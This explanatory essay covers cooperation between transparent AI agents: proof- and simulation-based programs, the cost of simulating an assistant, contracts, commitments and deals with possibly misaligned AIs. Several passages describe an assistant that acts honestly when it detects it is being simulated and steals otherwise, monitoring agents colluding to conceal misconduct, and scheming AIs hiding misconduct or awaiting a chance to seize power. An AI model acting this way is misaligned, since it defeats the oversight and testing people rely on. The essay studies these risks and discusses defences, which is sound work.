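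A sturdier program searches for a mathematical proof that its partner will help it, and refuses to help if it finds none. Two of these programs will help each other, even though each one's decision depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic. The theorem says that if you can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then you can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both programs help. If a short enough proof of it existed, both programs would find the proof and help, which would make the statement true. The programs can prove that this implication holds, so by the theorem they can prove that both help.

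Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, checked results of this kind by computer. They also settled what happens when the suspicious program meets its opposite, a generous program that helps unless it can prove that its partner will refuse. The suspicious program refuses and the generous one helps, however long they search for proofs. In the helping game, the suspicious program would get 4 and the generous one −1.

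Proofs are of little use with most real software. As *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes, no general method can verify what an arbitrary program will do.

### Simulating the partner

A simpler approach is to run the partner's program and copy its choice. But if both programs do this, each runs the other forever and neither ever chooses. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this problem with a small change:

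with probability ε, help; otherwise run the partner's program against this one and copy its choice

When two of these programs meet, the first either helps at once, with probability ε, or simulates the second. The simulated program likewise either helps at once or simulates the first, and so on, so the chain has 1/ε levels on average. With ε at 0.1, that is ten levels, and about one chain in 200 goes past 50. The last level always helps and every level above copies it, so the two programs always help each other.

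Refusing to help this program pays only if ε is large. A partner that always refuses receives help only when the program helps without looking, which is worth 4ε on average. A partner that always helps gets 3. Refusing is therefore no better than helping as long as

4ε ≤ 3, or ε ≤ 0.75

This matches the condition for repeated meetings, where two agents could keep helping each other if the weight on the next round was at least 1/4. Here the probability that the program simulates the other agent before acting, 1 − ε, must be at least 1/4. Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat, with the simulation replacing the previous round.

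With a smaller ε, the program loses less to cheats but needs more computing. When ε is 0.01, it loses only 0.01 on average to a partner that always refuses, but the average chain has 100 levels. If an agent built on a language model needed a minute to consider an invoice, a chain of that length would take more than an hour and a half.

Simulation is harder in larger groups. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, designed programs that reach a much wider range of outcomes, especially if they can all read the same stream of random numbers. Without that shared stream, a program that simulates two partners starts 2 − 2ε new simulations on average. When ε is below a half, that average exceeds one, so the simulations can multiply without end, which Cooper and colleagues call a "hydra of simulations".

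### What simulation is worth

In many real deals only one side can simulate the other, and doing so costs money. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, imagine that Alice has $100,000 in savings and is considering an AI assistant from a company called Bobble. If the assistant is honest, it will earn $50,000, which Alice and Bobble will split. If Bobble has told it to steal, Bobble will get the whole $150,000. Alice expects theft, so she declines. Bobble then shares some of the assistant's code, so Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run it in isolation and see what it will do.

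Even then, Bobble won't always be honest. If it were, Alice would stop paying for simulations, and Bobble could safely steal. In the equilibrium where they cooperate, Bobble steals 7% of the time and Alice simulates five times in six. At that theft rate, a simulation saves Alice 0.07 × $100,000 = $7,000 on average, which equals its price. Bobble gets $25,000 by being honest, and stealing brings in the same amount on average, $150,000/6, because Alice trusts it blindly one time in six. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000, while both would get nothing if Alice walked away.

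If the price of a simulation falls to $1,000, Alice still simulates five times in six, but Bobble steals only 1% of the time. The same reasoning applies to the importer, which could lose 80. If a perfect check costs 4, a calculating stranger would steal 5% of the time, because at that rate the check prevents an average loss of exactly 4. Earlier calculations assumed a fixed chance of good conduct, but a calculating stranger's chance of behaving well depends on the price of checking.

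Kovařík and colleagues proved that if lack of trust in the simulated agent is the only obstacle to cooperation, simulation that takes few enough resources creates an equilibrium that is better for both agents. They may not reach it, because the outcome in which Alice expects a theft and walks away is still an equilibrium.

In other situations, simulation can do harm. In one example, two partners can start a business worth 100 to each of them, and the first will protect the profits with a four-letter password. The second could try to guess the password and steal the money, but a wrong guess means jail, so guessing isn't worth the risk. If the second could easily simulate how the first picks a password, it would steal the money. Expecting this, the first would refuse to start the business.

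Simulation can even hurt the side that uses it. An agent that expects to be simulated can take a stubborn position in advance, knowing that the simulator will see it and have to adapt. If the simulator couldn't see that position beforehand, the agent might have to give way instead.

These results assume that a simulation reveals exactly what the agent will do. If the agent makes its final choice at random, a simulation may reveal only the odds of each choice. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) uses a trust game in which Alice gains 20 if Bob's robot cooperates and loses 100 if it doesn't. If Bob sends a robot that cheats at random 16% of the time, trusting it earns Alice 0.84 × 20 − 0.16 × 100 = 0.8 on average, slightly more than she would get by walking away. But if the simulation cost more than 0.8, she would have done better to walk away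 without running it.

### Using copies

Copying an agent makes long tests practical. A human clerk would need weeks to process the 299 trial payments that a certificate might require, and would remember the early ones while doing the later ones. A tester with 299 copies of an agent could run a different trial on each in an afternoon, and no copy would have any record of the other trials.

Copies may also have a reason to trust each other. If two agents run the same model with the same instructions, each can expect the other to choose as it does. Suppose an agent treats a similarity score s as the chance that its partner will make the same choice. In the helping game, helping then earns 3s − (1 − s) on average and refusing earns 4(1 − s), so helping is better if s is above 62.5%. Philosophers disagree about this reasoning because one agent's choice doesn't cause the other's.

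In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models a score for how similar they were to their partner in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. Six models never cooperated at 0% similarity and always did at 100%, and most of that increase occurred by 80%. GPT-5.4 mini refused to cooperate at any score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but stopped cooperating at higher scores.

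These responses would be easy to exploit. The Gemini and Claude models reacted even to scores that were random noise, and models that compared their own reasoning with a partner's tended to judge the two highly similar. A dishonest stranger could claim to be 95% similar. Even a true score would not show that the stranger can be trusted, since an agent can share the importer's model and still have secret instructions to steal.

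### Language models as readers

Language models can now read another agent's program and predict what it will do. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with the comments removed and the strategies' names disguised. It was still right 84% of the time when every name in the code was replaced with a meaningless string.

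Newer models probably do better, but most of the strategies weren't written to mislead a reader. In a second experiment, agents running Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other, and rewrote them after seeing the opponent's last program. Some agents had instructions to deceive when it would help. These agents tried to exploit their opponents more often and sometimes included misleading code, but they didn't score much better than the others. This is mildly encouraging, but when the experiment simulated evolution in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, populations of cooperative agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable.

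*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) described players' strategies in short, plain language instead of code. In each round, Claude Opus 4.6 read two players' strategies and decided whether the first player would split a sum of money with the second or keep it all. The winner among the nine strategies shared only with players that would share with it, and scored 59.1. A strategy that always shared scored 48.1, and one that never shared scored 40.4. Two other models agreed with at least 96% of Claude's decisions.

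This is a big improvement on a 2013 tournament, described by Glass, in which programs received each other's code and the top three ignored it and played at random. But when two strategies each share only if the other would, the rules allow either that both share or that both keep the money. The model chose sharing, though another reader might not. The model also carried out every strategy as written, so no player could publish a generous strategy and then follow a selfish one.

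### From theory to practice

A dishonest operator could show the importer one program and run another. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if both agents can change what they do without changing what their partner sees, the stable outcomes are the same as if neither could see anything. In the helping game, both agents then refuse to help. Hardware attestation can help show that the displayed code is the code being run, but only for the parts it measures.

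Partial information about each other can help agents cooperate. In Duclaux and colleagues' experiments with partial information, cooperation increased as the programs learned more about each other. Even knowing only a partner's model family might help a little.

Even if the stranger displays its weights honestly, they may be hard to interpret, since nobody can yet reliably predict a model's behavior from its weights. The importer can simulate the stranger without understanding the weights. But the simulation has to include the stranger's memory and tools, and everything the stranger will read during the job. The result no longer applies if a thief emails the stranger hidden instructions after the simulation.

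An agent may also notice that it is being simulated, through the same evaluation awareness that weakens other tests. Suppose Bobble's assistant recognises a fraction r of simulations and behaves honestly in those, but steals whenever the money is real. Even if Alice simulates every time, Bobble gets an average of $150,000 × r from this strategy, compared with $25,000 from honesty. Cheating is more profitable if r is more than one in six. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a far larger share of AISI's evaluations than that, so undetectable simulation is a strong assumption.

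Openness has other drawbacks. If a supplier could simulate the importer's purchasing agent, it could find the highest price the agent would accept. A thief could try millions of invoices on a copy until one made it change an account number. Oesterheld notes that firms don't want competitors to see how their trading programs work. A neutral testing firm could run the stranger's agent and tell the importer only whether the payment arrived. This would limit the exposure, but both sides would have to trust the testing firm.

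Openness between agents can also work against the people who rely on them. Developers sometimes use one AI agent to watch another. If each can verify that the other will keep quiet about misconduct, they can collude more safely. Duclaux and colleagues therefore suggest controlling how much such agents can learn about each other. A developer may want its agents to be easy for people to inspect but hard for other agents.

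### Binding an agent

An agent may be able to limit its own actions even if it can't show others what it will do. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of getting six language models to cooperate in four games where each player has an incentive not to. Without help, the models consistently refused to cooperate in one-off games. Repeated play helped much less when partners kept changing. Contracts and mediators were the most effective. In a contract, players agree to payments that depend on what each of them does. A mediator chooses on behalf of any players that delegate to it.

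In the helping game, a contract could require an agent that refuses help to pay 2 to a partner that helps. The payoffs become:

| | Second agent helps | Second agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First agent helps | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| First agent refuses | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each agent now gets 1 more by helping, whatever its partner does. Any payment above 1 would make helping the better choice. A mediator achieves the same result by publishing a rule in advance, such as "help if both agents delegate, and otherwise refuse". An agent that delegates risks nothing, because the mediator helps only a partner that has also delegated.

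The experiment enforced every contract automatically, whereas real agents need a court, an escrow service or software that neither side can change to enforce theirs. If the enforcement is reliable, binding has a big advantage over reputation when the stakes are high. In the earlier example, a reputation worth 30 could not deter a theft worth more than 30. But if the importer's bank will send the payment only to the supplier's account, the stranger can't divert it, however large it is.

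### Threats and mistakes

An agent that can bind itself to help can also bind itself to make threats. Suppose an agent publishes a program it cannot change, which helps 30% of the time if its partner always helps and refuses otherwise. The partner can accept and get 4 × 0.3 − 1 = 0.2 on average, or resist and get 0. If it cares only about its own payoff in this one meeting, it will accept, and the agent making the threat will get 3.7. But if both agents publish this program, neither meets the other's demand and both get 0.

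This creates a race to commit first. If an agent waits to learn more about its partner, the partner may make a demand first, so agents have a reason to bind themselves before they understand the situation. One defence is to bind an agent in advance never to give in to threats. That removes the reward for threatening it, but won't prevent damage if the other agent has already committed itself.

Hammond and colleagues list threats, extortion and mistaken commitments among the risks of agents that can bind themselves. They discuss Dead Hand, a Soviet system meant to make nuclear retaliation possible even if an attack killed the country's leaders. An enemy that knows about such a system has less reason to strike first. But if the system responds to a false alarm, the people who built it may be unable to stop it. By most accounts, a small crew still had to approve a launch, which made retaliation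 less certain and an accidental war less likely.

Commercial agents face a much milder version of this problem. If the importer's agent irrevocably commits to a payment and the invoice turns out to be forged, the importer must still pay the forger. Hammond and colleagues suggest keeping people involved and limiting agents' power to commit themselves. A sensible limit might be to let agents bind themselves to pay or help but not to harm anyone, much as courts enforce debts but not blackmail. Binding promises could also have a maximum amount and an expiry date. Any power to cancel a commitment should belong to a third party that gains nothing by cancelling, because a promise that the agent's own operator can cancel gives the other party little assurance.

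### Promises made to AI agents

AI agents sometimes have to decide whether to trust people. Some researchers think developers should offer deals to AI systems whose goals conflict with ours but which are too weak to be sure of seizing power. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* describes the usual form of these deals. The AI promises to be safe and useful for a fixed term, such as 2026 to 2028, and people promise to compensate it later, but only if they can verify that it kept its promise and would spend the reward acceptably. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* gives the main argument for such deals, which is that an AI must act uncooperatively if it has no cooperative options.

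The AI has little reason to believe the promise. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* stresses how vulnerable AI systems are to being misled, because people have so much control over them. A developer can write an AI's instructions, edit its notes and forge the emails it reads. The developer can also test 1,000 versions of an offer on 1,000 copies of the AI and use the most persuasive version. The methods that would help the importer inspect a stranger therefore make it harder for an AI to trust its developer.

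Developers have also given models good reason to be suspicious. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* points out that people routinely lie to AI systems when testing them. A model that receives a generous offer could reasonably conclude that the offer is another test.

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* observes that people have to offer an AI more when it doubts they will keep their side of a deal. Suppose an AI would accept a guaranteed reward of 30. If it thinks there is a 90% chance that people will deliver the reward, they have to offer about 33. If it thinks the chance is 10%, they have to offer 300, and if it is sure they won't deliver, no offer is large enough.

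A developer could respond with a policy of never lying about certain things, such as offers of payment, even in tests. It could then no longer use fake offers to find out which models would accept a bribe. The model would also need to know that the policy was real. A public policy that outsiders monitor and many independent documents discuss would be harder to fake than a line in the model's instructions. An AI with wide internet access could check such a policy more easily than one that sees only short messages from its developer, but giving an untrusted AI that access creates its own risks.

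*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* suggests prioritizing deals that people can verifiably complete soon, which depend less on long-term promises. For example, a developer could make a small donation of the AI's choice and show it the receipt before asking for anything in return. The AI would still have to judge whether the receipt was genuine, but it would not have to predict what the company's managers will do in 2028.

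An AI might believe a promise and still not change its behaviour, which *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* treats as a separate problem. The AI might want something that nobody should give it, or expect to gain more by waiting for a chance to seize power. People would also have to verify that it had kept its side of the deal, and a deceptive AI could accept the reward while hiding its misconduct.

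An AI that believed promises too easily would also be dangerous, because an impostor could fool it, as one fooled the agent Ash. Anyone who learned what a developer's real offers looked like could fake one to persuade an agent to leak data or ignore its instructions. The agent would need a way to tell real offers from fake ones, and at present it would usually have to rely on software that its developer or operator controls.
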